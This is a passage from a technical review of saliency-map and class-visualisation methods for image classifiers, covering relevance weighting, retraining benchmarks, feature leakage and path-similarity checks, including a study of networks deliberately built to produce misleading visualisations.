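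Running VITAL on a network with random weights would help to measure how much of a visualisation's appearance comes from the photographs. If people could still recognise the fox, its appearance would depend little on what the network had learned. Görgün and colleagues do not report such a control.

### Weighting activations by relevance

VITAL has a second version that includes the chosen output. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the value of one output and distributes it backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

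$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to neuron $j$ and $R_i$ is its relevance score. If the layer adds no constants, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Practical versions of LRP modify the rule to keep the denominator away from zero. Unlike in a gradient map, an inactive feature gets no relevance.

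The relevance-weighted version of VITAL replaces the activations $A_l$ in the matching term with the products $A_l \odot R_l$. Görgün and colleagues illustrate the reason with a neuron inside ResNet-50 that detects ears. In an earlier block, one channel was active on an animal's ears and another on the background, but according to LRP, only the ear channel was relevant to the neuron. Visualisations made by matching activations alone also included background features, which weighting by relevance avoided.

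Suppose the ear and background channels both have an activation of 8, with a relevance of 0.5 for the ear and 0 for the background. Matching activations sets a target of 8 for both channels, while matching the products of activation and relevance sets targets of 4 for the ear and 0 for the background. The background channel meets its target at any activation as long as its relevance stays at zero, so the weighting allows the background to be drawn but doesn't encourage it.

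Multiplying activation by relevance also counts activation twice, because the relevance score already contains it. In a single layer with a linear output, $R_i = a_i w_i$, so the product is $a_i^2 w_i$. Doubling the activation quadruples the product, so strongly activated features get disproportionate weight.

The main results for classes do not use this weighting. Görgün and colleagues use plain activations for class outputs and weighted activations for inner neurons, as they state in the paper's appendix and again in their conference slides. The table above and the class images in the user studies therefore test only distribution matching.

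For class outputs, the appendix shows the effect of relevance only in pictures. In the main example, a mushroom called the agaric, the image made without relevance resembles a whole mushroom, while the one made with it concentrates on the cap and the colour of the spore print. Görgün and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 uses only these features to identify the class. They describe a trade-off between the whole mushroom, which people find easier to understand, and the reduced image, which is more faithful to how the network classifies.

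That conclusion is plausible but untested. Nobody removed the stem from photographs of agarics to see whether ResNet-50 still recognised them. The relevance-weighted runs also used extra smoothing and pixel penalties, which might explain some of the missing detail. There are no classification rates, CLIP results or ratings for the weighted class images.

Relevance to a class score also differs from relevance to the classifier's choice. In the earlier fish example, with one unit of fin and one of water, LRP divides the tench score of 5 into 3 for the fin and 2 for the water, although the water does not help separate tench from shark. Starting LRP from the margin instead would give the fin 2 and the water 0. Görgün and colleagues did not try this, but it would only require changing the starting value of the backward pass.

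### Starting from one photograph

Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, also use real images, but they start from one photograph and strengthen what raises a chosen output. For a class score, they maximise

$$S_c(\tau(I)) - \lambda \lVert A_l(\tau(I)) - A_l(\tau(I_0)) \rVert_2,$$

where $I_0$ is the photograph and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. They average over 16 such transformations at each step. A small $\lambda$ lets new features spread across the whole image, while a large one prevents visible changes. The choice of layer matters too. Comparing pixels directly produces faint patterns everywhere, comparing deep layers produces distortions, and early layers give the best results.

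A viewer can compare the starting photograph with the optimised image and attribute the differences to the optimisation, which makes it easier to see what the classifier contributed. In one example, the network had classified a barber's shop as a truck, and strengthening the truck score suggested that it had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the truck's side. VITAL has no such starting photograph, so a viewer cannot tell which parts the classifier added.

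The comparison can still mislead, because ascent adds features that the photograph did not contain. When Hamblin and colleagues used ascent to raise the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, the image changed substantially, even though the iguana had originally lowered that score. They therefore use a saliency map to hide changes in regions that originally contributed little to the score. They scale the map against many other photographs, because scaling each map by its own maximum would make some region look important in every photograph.

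The method's images produce internal activations much like those of ordinary photographs of the class, but the evidence that they help people is weaker. Participants chose which of two similar photographs would strongly activate a feature. They were right 58.4% of the time after seeing an accentuated image, 55.9% after seeing photographs that strongly activate the feature, and 50.3% with no explanation. Hamblin and colleagues report a significant benefit ($p = 0.021$), but their reported standard errors, about 5 percentage points each, are too large for a two-sample test to produce that value. They also warn that staying close to a photograph may hide spurious features, which sometimes show up only in images that depart from it.

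### Learned image generators

Görgün and colleagues avoid learned image generators because, as Olah and colleagues argued, the generator's contribution is hard to separate from the classifier's.

A 2026 method that uses a generator helps to show why. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, they nudge the image towards a higher activation $s(I)$ of a chosen feature inside the network. The aim is to draw images from the distribution

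$$q(I) \propto p(I) \exp(\beta s(I)),$$

where $p(I)$ is how probable the image is according to the generator and $\beta$ sets the strength of the nudge.

Suppose $s$ depends only on fins, and the generator assigns a fish in water 50 times the probability of an otherwise identical fish on a plain background. Both images have the same $s$, so the factor $\exp(\beta s)$ cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, and about 98% of these samples will show water whatever the value of $\beta$. Comparing them with samples made without the nudge does not solve the problem, because if fins and water usually occur together in the generator's images, a nudge towards fins also makes water more common.

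Reference photographs influence VITAL's visualisations in a similar way, since photographs of fish also contain water. But a user can look through 50 photographs, replace any that show water and run the method again. A generator's training set is much harder to inspect or change.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 100 features of the vision network DINOv3. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which steers a generator through text prompts. The researchers did not compare their method with VITAL, which they classify as activation maximisation even though its objective does not maximise any activation. They acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural-looking evidence that the network uses.

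## Testing whether the saliency map marks discriminative features

A class visualisation that depends on a saliency map inherits the map's errors, so it makes sense to test the map before relying on the visualisation. If the map marks the wrong pixels, Addepalli and colleagues' learning-rate map strengthens the wrong features, and a transparency map fades the right ones. The test that takes the least compute requires no training, but the more informative ones require training dozens of new networks.

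### Randomising the network

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a network with random weights produces the same saliency map as the trained one, the map cannot show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turn this into a test:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random values and compute the map again.
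3. Continue backwards through the network, one block of layers at a time, until all the weights are random.
4. After each replacement, measure how similar the new map is to the original, for example by how far the two agree on the ranking of the pixels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network.

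Looking at the maps is not enough to tell whether they pass the test. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the result by the pixel values. Because of this multiplication, a small bird in one photograph remained visible in the maps even after several blocks of the network were randomised. But so many entries had changed sign that the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

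A second test requires one training run. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed again, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as evidence for the class.

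The result also depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, as did plain gradients. In a picture with one prominent object, a saliency map of a random network may mark that object because there is nothing else to mark.

Passing this test shows only that the map depends on the weights. In the earlier fish classifier, the gradient of the tench score comes entirely from the weights, but it marks water, which does not distinguish tench from shark.

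### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, test a map by removing what it marks. They call the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
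4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

A larger fall in accuracy after retraining indicates a better map. The test needs 25 training runs for each type of map on each dataset, but without retraining the result would be hard to interpret. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, while a retrained network reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the altered photographs, not from missing information.

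On ImageNet and two smaller collections of bird and food photographs, Hooker and colleagues found that removing the pixels marked by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. The rankings apparently used the signs of the gradients, so a pixel with a large negative gradient counted as unimportant. When the researchers squared the values before ranking them, all three methods did slightly better than random. Maps that steer or fade a class visualisation generally use the size of the gradient, so the squared results are more relevant to most class visualisations, but they are only weak evidence that the maps mark discriminative features.

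One of ROAR's biases is that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For example, the network may recognise a fox from a fox-shaped hole.

The shape of the removed area also affects ROAR results. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of each photograph in a set of 200 bird species. Retrained networks reached 62.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 5.3% when they formed a single random rectangle, though neither choice uses any information about a network. Blurring a saliency map, which makes its top-ranked pixels clump together, improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although a blur cannot add information about the classifier. By the same reasoning, the growing circle that Addepalli and colleagues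 use to get a single object would probably do well in ROAR wherever it was placed on the bird.

### Comparing the top with the bottom

ROAR removes only the top-ranked pixels. To test the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more, Shah and colleagues compare them with the bottom-ranked ones. They make two versions of the dataset, one showing only the top-ranked $k$% of each image's pixels and the other only the bottom-ranked $k$%, and train new networks on each. The score is the difference in accuracy:

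$$\text{DiffROAR}(A, k) = \text{PredPower}(A_k^{\text{top}}) - \text{PredPower}(A_k^{\text{bot}}).$$

Here $A$ is the method that ranks the pixels, and PredPower is the best accuracy that a network of the same design can reach on the partly hidden images. Shah and colleagues estimate it from five training runs. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that a new network can classify images more accurately from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

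Plain gradients often got negative scores. Shah and colleagues tested ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. On both datasets, the scores were negative whenever less than 40% of an image's pixels were visible. With 20% of the pixels visible, gradients from three other convolutional designs scored about −5, 1 and 2 percentage points. Gradients from simpler, fully connected networks scored above zero on photographs of house numbers but no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing.

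Adversarially trained networks did much better. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly, in the way that most increases the network's error, and teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly. These networks' gradients scored above zero on all four datasets at every level below 100%. For the three other convolutional designs, the score was about 15 points with 20% of the pixels visible.

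Both ROAR and DiffROAR assume that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that networks of the same design usually learn similar features, but such networks can still have different maps. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, 2023) reports that gradients vary considerably with the random initial weights, and that this noise grows with the network's depth. If the classifier can be trained twice, comparing the two maps is therefore useful, because an area that appears in only one may be there by chance.

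### Feature leakage

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels the network should use. BlockMNIST avoids this problem by stacking a handwritten digit and an uninformative square pattern in random order. Standard networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, yet their gradients highlighted both the digit block and the pattern block.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the changing position of the digit was responsible. They made a second version of the dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the upper block. The gradients of standard networks trained on this version highlighted only the digit. These networks had also learned to rely on the digit's position, since their accuracy fell to about 55%, little better than guessing, when the digit was in the lower block.

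Shah and colleagues call the effect feature leakage. A gradient map of one image highlights both the discriminative features in that image and the places where such features occur in other images. The gradient correctly measures how the score would change if the pixels changed, and drawing part of a digit over the square pattern might well change the score. This sensitivity doesn't show that the pattern itself matters.

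A theorem shows that leakage can be complete in networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. It assumes that each input consists of several blocks, with the signal in one block chosen at random from the first half, and that any noise is small. Among the classifiers that separate the two classes by the widest possible margin, there is one whose gradient has the same size in every block in the first half and is zero in all the others. This gradient shows which blocks can carry the signal, but not which one carries it in a particular input.

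The simplest case has ten coordinates and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One of the first five coordinates equals the label and the other nine are zero. A classifier can get every input right by adding up the first five coordinates:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5.$$

For the input with $x_3 = 1$, the score is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. The map marks $x_1$ as strongly as $x_3$, although $x_1$ is zero and contributes nothing to the score. The classifier is linear, so its gradient, and therefore its map, is the same for every input. A network with a hidden layer could mark only $x_3$, but when Shah and colleagues trained such networks with 10,000 hidden units, the networks' gradients also gave equal weight to all five coordinates.

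Leakage may be one reason why class visualisations grown from noise repeat objects, although this is an inference that Shah and colleagues did not test. In a photograph, leakage adds false positions to the object's true one. Noise contains no object yet, so every position where the training photographs showed one is equally plausible. In the ten-coordinate example, gradient ascent from a blank input raises the first five coordinates together and ends with five copies of a signal that every real input contains once. A learning-rate map built from the same gradient would keep the last five coordinates at zero, but it would give the first five equal rates and produce the same five copies. The position chosen for growing a single object may also partly reflect where photographers tend to place their subjects. In a deep network, the gradients change as the image develops, so the first object to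 take shape may still gain an advantage over the others.

### Features the classifier uses that say nothing about the class

A map can also mark a feature that the classifier really does use, although the feature on its own carries no information about the class. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers:

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}.$$

The signal is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the noise is the same in $x_1$ and $x_2$. The best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$, which leaves only the signal. Its gradient is $(1, -1)$, so a map of gradient sizes marks both inputs equally. But $x_2$ has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't distinguish them on its own. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the best possible accuracies are as follows.

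| Inputs available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 100% |
| $x_1$ only | 69% |
| $x_2$ only | 50% |

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that an optimal classifier has to use any available suppressors to remove noise from the features that carry information. In a photograph, $x_1$ might be the brightness of an animal's coat and $x_2$ the brightness of the wall behind it. The classifier can use the wall's brightness to estimate how strong the light is, and so judge whether the coat is pale or dark.

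We must therefore distinguish features that the classifier uses from features that are informative about the class. Changing $x_2$ can change the classifier's choice, so $x_2$ is a discriminative feature in the sense used for class visualisations, and a map that marks it is correct. But maximising the score raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, which would give a picture of a pale animal in front of a dark wall. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the class tends to appear in front of dark walls, when the classifier uses the wall only to correct for the light.

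ROAR and DiffROAR measure what a new network can learn from the pixels that remain, not which pixels the original classifier used. A new network that receives only $x_2$ can do no better than guess, so DiffROAR would penalise a map for ranking $x_2$ first even if the original classifier used $x_2$ as heavily as $x_1$. A poor score on either test is a reason to suspect the map, but it does not prove that the map misrepresents the classifier.

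Some saliency maps highlight features regardless of whether the network uses them or whether they help distinguish the classes. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a set of photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped distinguish the classes. In the second, half of each class had it, and in the third, none of the photographs did. The networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark. The chance that they would rank a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark became equally common in both classes.

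The maps hardly reflected this difference. They gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent, whichever version the network had been trained on. When the first two versions were compared, whether the watermark was informative explained at most 3% of the variation in that importance.

The networks may have used the watermark in every version, for instance as a suppressor, but a further experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Clark and colleagues stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained new networks that performed just as well. Two of the five methods, Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP, then gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. These methods seem to respond largely to the size of the stored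 numbers. Clark and colleagues did not test plain gradients, but their result is a reason for caution about visualisations that weight features by LRP relevance.

### Remedies

Each remedy below corrects a particular error but leaves others in place, and none produces a map that is independent of the method's assumptions. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method of this kind defines importance through its own assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

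**Adversarial training** is the best-supported remedy for leakage. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The ten-coordinate example shows why this might happen. If an adversary may change every coordinate by up to 0.35, the simple sum fails, because five changes of −0.35 turn a score of 1 into −0.75. A robust classifier can ignore any coordinate between −0.5 and 0.5 and count only the excess beyond that range. For the input with $x_3 = 1$, the adversary can lower $x_3$ only to 0.65, which still counts, and cannot push any other coordinate past the threshold. The classifier's gradient at this input is 1 for $x_3$ and 0 for every other coordinate, so there is no leakage.

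However, adversarial training produces a different network, usually with lower accuracy on ordinary images. It helps someone who is still choosing a classifier. But for someone who has to explain an existing classifier, a clean map of the adversarially trained version may show features that the original does not rely on.

**Averaging over noisy copies** helps only when the gradients are combined in certain ways. Hooker and colleagues found that SmoothGrad with 15 copies did no better in ROAR than a single gradient map, and often did worse. Squaring each gradient before averaging, or taking the variance across the copies, made it far better than random. Squaring keeps gradients of opposite sign from cancelling out. For a learning-rate map, this favours taking the size of each gradient before adding it to the total, as MACO does for its transparency map. But part of the improvement may come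 from the shape of the removed areas. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both variants tended to remove whole objects, and compact areas score well in ROAR whatever they contain.

Ordinary SmoothGrad does better in recent comparisons that use other measures. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), averaging over 50 copies raised a localisation score from 0.556 for plain gradients to 0.789 and made the maps much more stable under small changes to the image. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) finds that SmoothGrad still spreads importance into the background around the object, more than the paper's own method does. Both results concern how well the maps separate the object from the background, so they do not show whether the marked pixels are discriminative. Averaging also does not prevent leakage, since Shah and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, Integrated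 Gradients, LRP and two other methods all highlighted the uninformative block in BlockMNIST.

**Comparing maps across classes** addresses features that several classes share. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, identify the use of a single class score as a main reason why saliency maps look unspecific. An earlier version of the paper, *Now you see me!*, describes the procedure:

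1. Compute a map $H_c$ for each class $c$ in a chosen set of $K$ classes.
2. At each pixel, apply a softmax across the classes, after dividing the map values by 0.1. This gives each class a share $M_c$ of the pixel.
3. Keep the pixel for class $c$ only if its share exceeds $1/K$ by more than 0.01, and multiply the original value by the share.

In the fish example, suppose the tench map has a value of 0.3 for the fin and 0.2 for the water, while the shark map has 0.1 and 0.2. The tench's share of the fin is $e^3/(e^3 + e^1)$, or 88%, so the fin stays. Its share of the water is 50%, so the water disappears.

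The outcome depends on which classes are in the set. If the set also includes a fox, whose map is zero for water, the tench's share of the water is 47%. That is well above one third, so the water stays. Walter and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the set: classes that suit the task, the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or only the most and least probable classes. The last option would compare the tench with something like the fox and keep the water. To find out what separates a class from its closest rival, the set should contain just those two.

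The latest version of the paper reports up to twofold improvements across 18 attribution methods and seven network designs. The earlier version gives details for the grid-pointing game. In this game, four photographs of different classes form a square, and the map for each class should mark the correct quarter. For a ResNet-50, the share of importance in the correct quarter rose from 35% to 89% with guided backpropagation and from 72% to 91% with Grad-CAM. However, the game suits the method because the comparison uses exactly the four classes in the picture. On ordinary scenes with labelled objects, the average gain was only 4 percentage points. In a test that restores pixels in order of importance without retraining, scores rose by 0.01 or 0.02 for a ResNet-50 but mostly fell for a vision transformer.

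On the project's web page, Walter and colleagues describe a photograph of a cougar in which the comparison singled out the ear. Removing only the ear greatly reduced the network's confidence. This is more direct evidence than the grid game, which doesn't test whether the classifier uses the marked feature, but it comes from only one picture.

Work on language models has led to the same conclusion about single scores. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes applying LRP to the raw score of one word in GPT-2, an early language model. That score is typically around −100, an arbitrary offset that doesn't affect the model's predictions, and LRP explained the offset. The fix was to start from the difference between two scores, or from the score minus the average.

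Comparing classes does not remove leakage. In the ten-coordinate example, the map for one class has +1 in each of the first five coordinates and the map for the other has −1, so the comparison keeps all five. Adversarial training does not remove shared features. Adding the same function to every class score leaves the confidences unchanged for both ordinary and altered images, so the training does not penalise it. A class visualisation steered by a saliency map may therefore need adversarial training to find the right place and class comparison to find the right features.

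## Testing whether the network treats the visualisation like a natural image

Even when a saliency map marks the right features, it can steer the ascent towards an image that the network processes quite differently from a photograph. Such an image may get a very high class score but reveal little about how the network classifies photographs. Path similarity tests for this problem by measuring, layer by layer, how closely the activations caused by a generated image resemble those caused by photographs of the class.

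### Different routes to the same score

Many combinations of activations in the second-to-last layer give the same class score. Suppose the tench score is $2h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1$ responds to fins and $h_2$ to scale texture. A photograph with $h_1 = 4$ and $h_2 = 2$ scores 10. A visualisation with $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 10$ also scores 10, even if no photograph activates $h_2$ that strongly. Someone who saw only the visualisation would conclude that the network recognises a tench by its scales, although fins supply 8 of the 10 points in the photograph.

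Görgün and colleagues compared the activations that photographs and visualisations of five dog classes caused in the same layer. They used t-SNE, which places similar sets of activations close together on a flat plot. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The Fourier-based visualisations all landed on a single point away from all the photographs, whichever breed they were meant to show. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right clusters, as expected from a method that matches activations. DeepInversion's images also fell in the right clusters, although it was hard to recognise a dog in them. An image can therefore cause natural activations without looking natural to people.

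### Measuring path similarity

A t-SNE plot distorts distances and covers only one layer. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, introduced a check that gives a number for every layer. They applied it to Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet:

1. Pick some classes at random and generate several visualisations of each. Geirhos and colleagues made 10 for each of 10 classes, using the method of Olah and colleagues.
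2. Collect photographs of the same classes and discard any that the network misclassifies.
3. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in every layer.
4. In each layer, compute the rank correlation between each visualisation and photographs of its class, and average the results.
5. Do the same for pairs of photographs from the same class, and for pairs from different classes.
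6. Rescale the average from step 4 so that different-class pairs are at 0 and same-class pairs at 1.

If $\rho_l$ is the average rank correlation in layer $l$, the last step is

$$s_l = \frac{\rho_l^{\text{vis}} - \rho_l^{\text{diff}}}{\rho_l^{\text{same}} - \rho_l^{\text{diff}}}.$$

The path similarity is 0.3 when the correlations are 0.50 for same-class photographs, 0.40 for different-class photographs and 0.43 for the visualisations. Rank correlation compares only the order of the activations, so (5, 1, 3) and (90, 2, 40) correlate perfectly. Activating the whole layer more strongly than a photograph does therefore doesn't lower a visualisation's score.

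The check needs a lot of computation, because the largest layer of Inception-V1 has 802,816 activations. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair of ImageNet validation photographs in every layer would take about 1,800 years, so they used a sample of pairs.

Path similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, meaning that activations from photographs of a class resembled those from its visualisations about as much as they resembled those from photographs of unrelated classes. Similarity rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but argue that the two should still match in the middle and later layers, which respond to parts of objects and more complex patterns. They conclude that these visualisations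 do not explain how the network processes photographs.

To find out whether any unfamiliar image would fail in this way, they also recomputed the two reference levels with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set with the same classes, and NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore cannot explain the low similarity, though the visualisations may be much further from the training data than NINCO is.

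A value of 0 shows that the visualisations lack the activations typical of their class. It does not show that they are unlike photographs in general, which would require values well below 0. A photograph of an aeroplane also scores about 0 against photographs of cats, and the network processes it normally. The early layers also provide weaker evidence than the middle ones. In the early layers, two cats are hardly more alike than a cat and an aeroplane, and calculating the score means dividing by that small gap. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where the gap was below 0.01, but with a gap of 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the raw correlation still moves the result by half the scale.

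The correlation also depends on position, because it pairs each activation with the one at the same place in the other image. A visualisation with objects all over the frame may correlate poorly with photographs that have one object in the middle, even if both contain the same features. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

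### Networks built to show the wrong picture

To find out how far a visualisation can depart from a network's behaviour on photographs, Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which the two have nothing to do with each other. In one example, they replace a unit $F$, which responds to feathers, with a unit $A$ that behaves like $F$ on photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. This needs a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts and a small detector $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images:

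$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F + kE - k).$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. Suppose $k = 100$, $D = 3$ and $F = 8$. For a photograph, the first term is $\max(0, 3 - 100) = 0$ and the second is 8, so $A$ equals $F$. For a synthetic image, the first term is 3 and the second is $\max(0, 8 - 100) = 0$, so $A$ equals $D$. The ascent starts from noise, which the detector classifies as synthetic, so only doughnuts can raise the output throughout the ascent.

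Geirhos and colleagues trained the detector on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of gradient ascent. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly. They then gave every class in Inception-V1 its own version of the circuit. In one network, each class had the visualisation of the class 100 places away in the list. A variant of the circuit could make a visualisation resemble the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector occasionally mistook a photograph for a synthetic image.

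A second technique needs no detector, because visualisations usually cause larger activations than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added filters to one layer of a ResNet-50. These filters stay at zero for photographs and respond only when activations exceed the range that photographs cause. All 512 channels in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, but accuracy did not change. The technique also worked when the ascent started from a photograph instead of noise.

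Saliency guidance would probably not help against the first technique. A learning-rate or transparency map built during the ascent uses the same gradients as the ascent, so it would mark the doughnut as the important feature of the feather class. Path similarity might reveal the manipulation, because in the earlier layers a picture of a doughnut should activate different units from a photograph of a feather.

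These experiments show that a network can behave well on photographs and still produce almost any visualisation. This matters most to an auditor inspecting a network trained by someone else, and Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on feature visualisation for that purpose. The experiments do not show that an ordinary network's visualisations are wrong, because an ordinary network lacks the circuit used in them. The direct evidence about ordinary networks is the low path similarity in Inception-V1, which comes from one network, ten classes and one visualisation method.

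### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that visualisations based on maximisation cannot be guaranteed to work without strong assumptions about the network. Let $f$ be any output of the network, scaled between 0 and 1, for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The visualisation gives a user the images that maximise and minimise $f$, along with the corresponding values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The user applies some rule to this information to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

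A rule that uses no images and always guesses the midpoint, $(f_{\max} + f_{\min})/2$, is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every network output $f$, there is another possible network output $f'$ with the same visualisation, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

The proof is easiest to follow with a single input. Suppose $f$ is lowest at 0 and highest at 1. One such function stays at the minimum until the input reaches 0.5 and then climbs to the maximum. Another climbs to the maximum by 0.5 and then stays there. Both have the same highest and lowest points, but at 0.5 one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so any prediction for that input must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. Neural networks can represent both functions exactly, and training on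 suitable data could produce either.

Restricting the type of function helps surprisingly little. The theorem also covers functions that only rise or only fall, and for convex functions the unavoidable error drops from half the range to a quarter. A guarantee is possible for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input. If users know a low limit on how fast the function can change, they can also predict whether a new image will score closer to the maximum or the minimum.

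Users can fail to predict even a linear function of several pixels from its visualisation. The image that maximises the function within the pixel limits sets each pixel to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its weight, so it doesn't show the weight's size. But the usual penalty on large pixel values can make the sizes visible, as in the linear classifier whose class visualisation was a picture of its weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty could make linear functions predictable.

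The theorem is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training on real photographs produces a network that misleads its users. The error may also occur on an image that nobody would photograph. People do predict some networks' responses from visualisations better than chance. This is consistent with the theorem, because a rule can work well for one network and fail for another. But users cannot tell from the visualisation alone which kind of network they have.

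### Visualisations that pass the check

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, replied to an early version of the paper by Geirhos and colleagues with visualisations that do well on path similarity. Their method adjusts the pixels directly, without the Fourier parameterisation, in two stages. The first stage changes a random image until the network gives all the classes about the same probability. The second raises the target's class score and penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, while applying random transformations much stronger than those used for class impressions. The transformations rescale the image by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotate it by up to 180 degrees and shift it by up to half its width or height.

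For 11 random ImageNet classes, Tagade and Rumbelow averaged the activations of 100 photographs per class. They then measured how close the activations of various images came to that average, using rank correlation and L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between activations).

| | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of generated images | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of same-class photographs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
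| Rank correlation of other-class photographs | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Layers where generated images were closer by L1 distance than same-class photographs | 55 of 67 | 150 of 223 |
| Layers where generated images had a higher rank correlation than same-class photographs | 38 of 67 | 147 of 224 |

"Saliency-guided class visualisation" reports correlations of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.33 for three ResNet-18 visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues, all below the average for photographs of other classes. The paper's own images for the same three classes reached 0.53 to 0.61. Maximising a class score therefore does not have to produce low path similarity.

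The stronger claim, that the generated images are closer to the class than real photographs are, means less than it seems. Suppose a channel has three positions and responds to a fish, which is on the left in one photograph, in the middle in another and on the right in a third. The activations are (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6), and their average is (2, 2, 2). Each photograph has an L1 distance of 8 from the average. An image with three fainter fish and activations of (4, 4, 4) has a distance of only 6, so it is closer to the average than any of the photographs, even though none of them repeats the fish.

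Comparing images one by one does not remove this advantage. If every image's activations are first put on a common scale, an image's average correlation with a set of photographs equals a constant times its correlation with their mean. When photographs correlate with one another at 0.25 on average, an image at the mean correlates with them at about 0.5. A path similarity above 1 therefore indicates that an image is unusually typical, not that it is more natural than a photograph.

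The choice of transformations also favours the method. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 settings and kept the one with the highest rank correlation for goldfish in ResNet-18, so the measure is no longer an independent test. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, though, and the settings worked equally well on Inception-V1, so the tuning evidently generalised. But it may have improved path similarity without making the images a better guide to what the network relies on.

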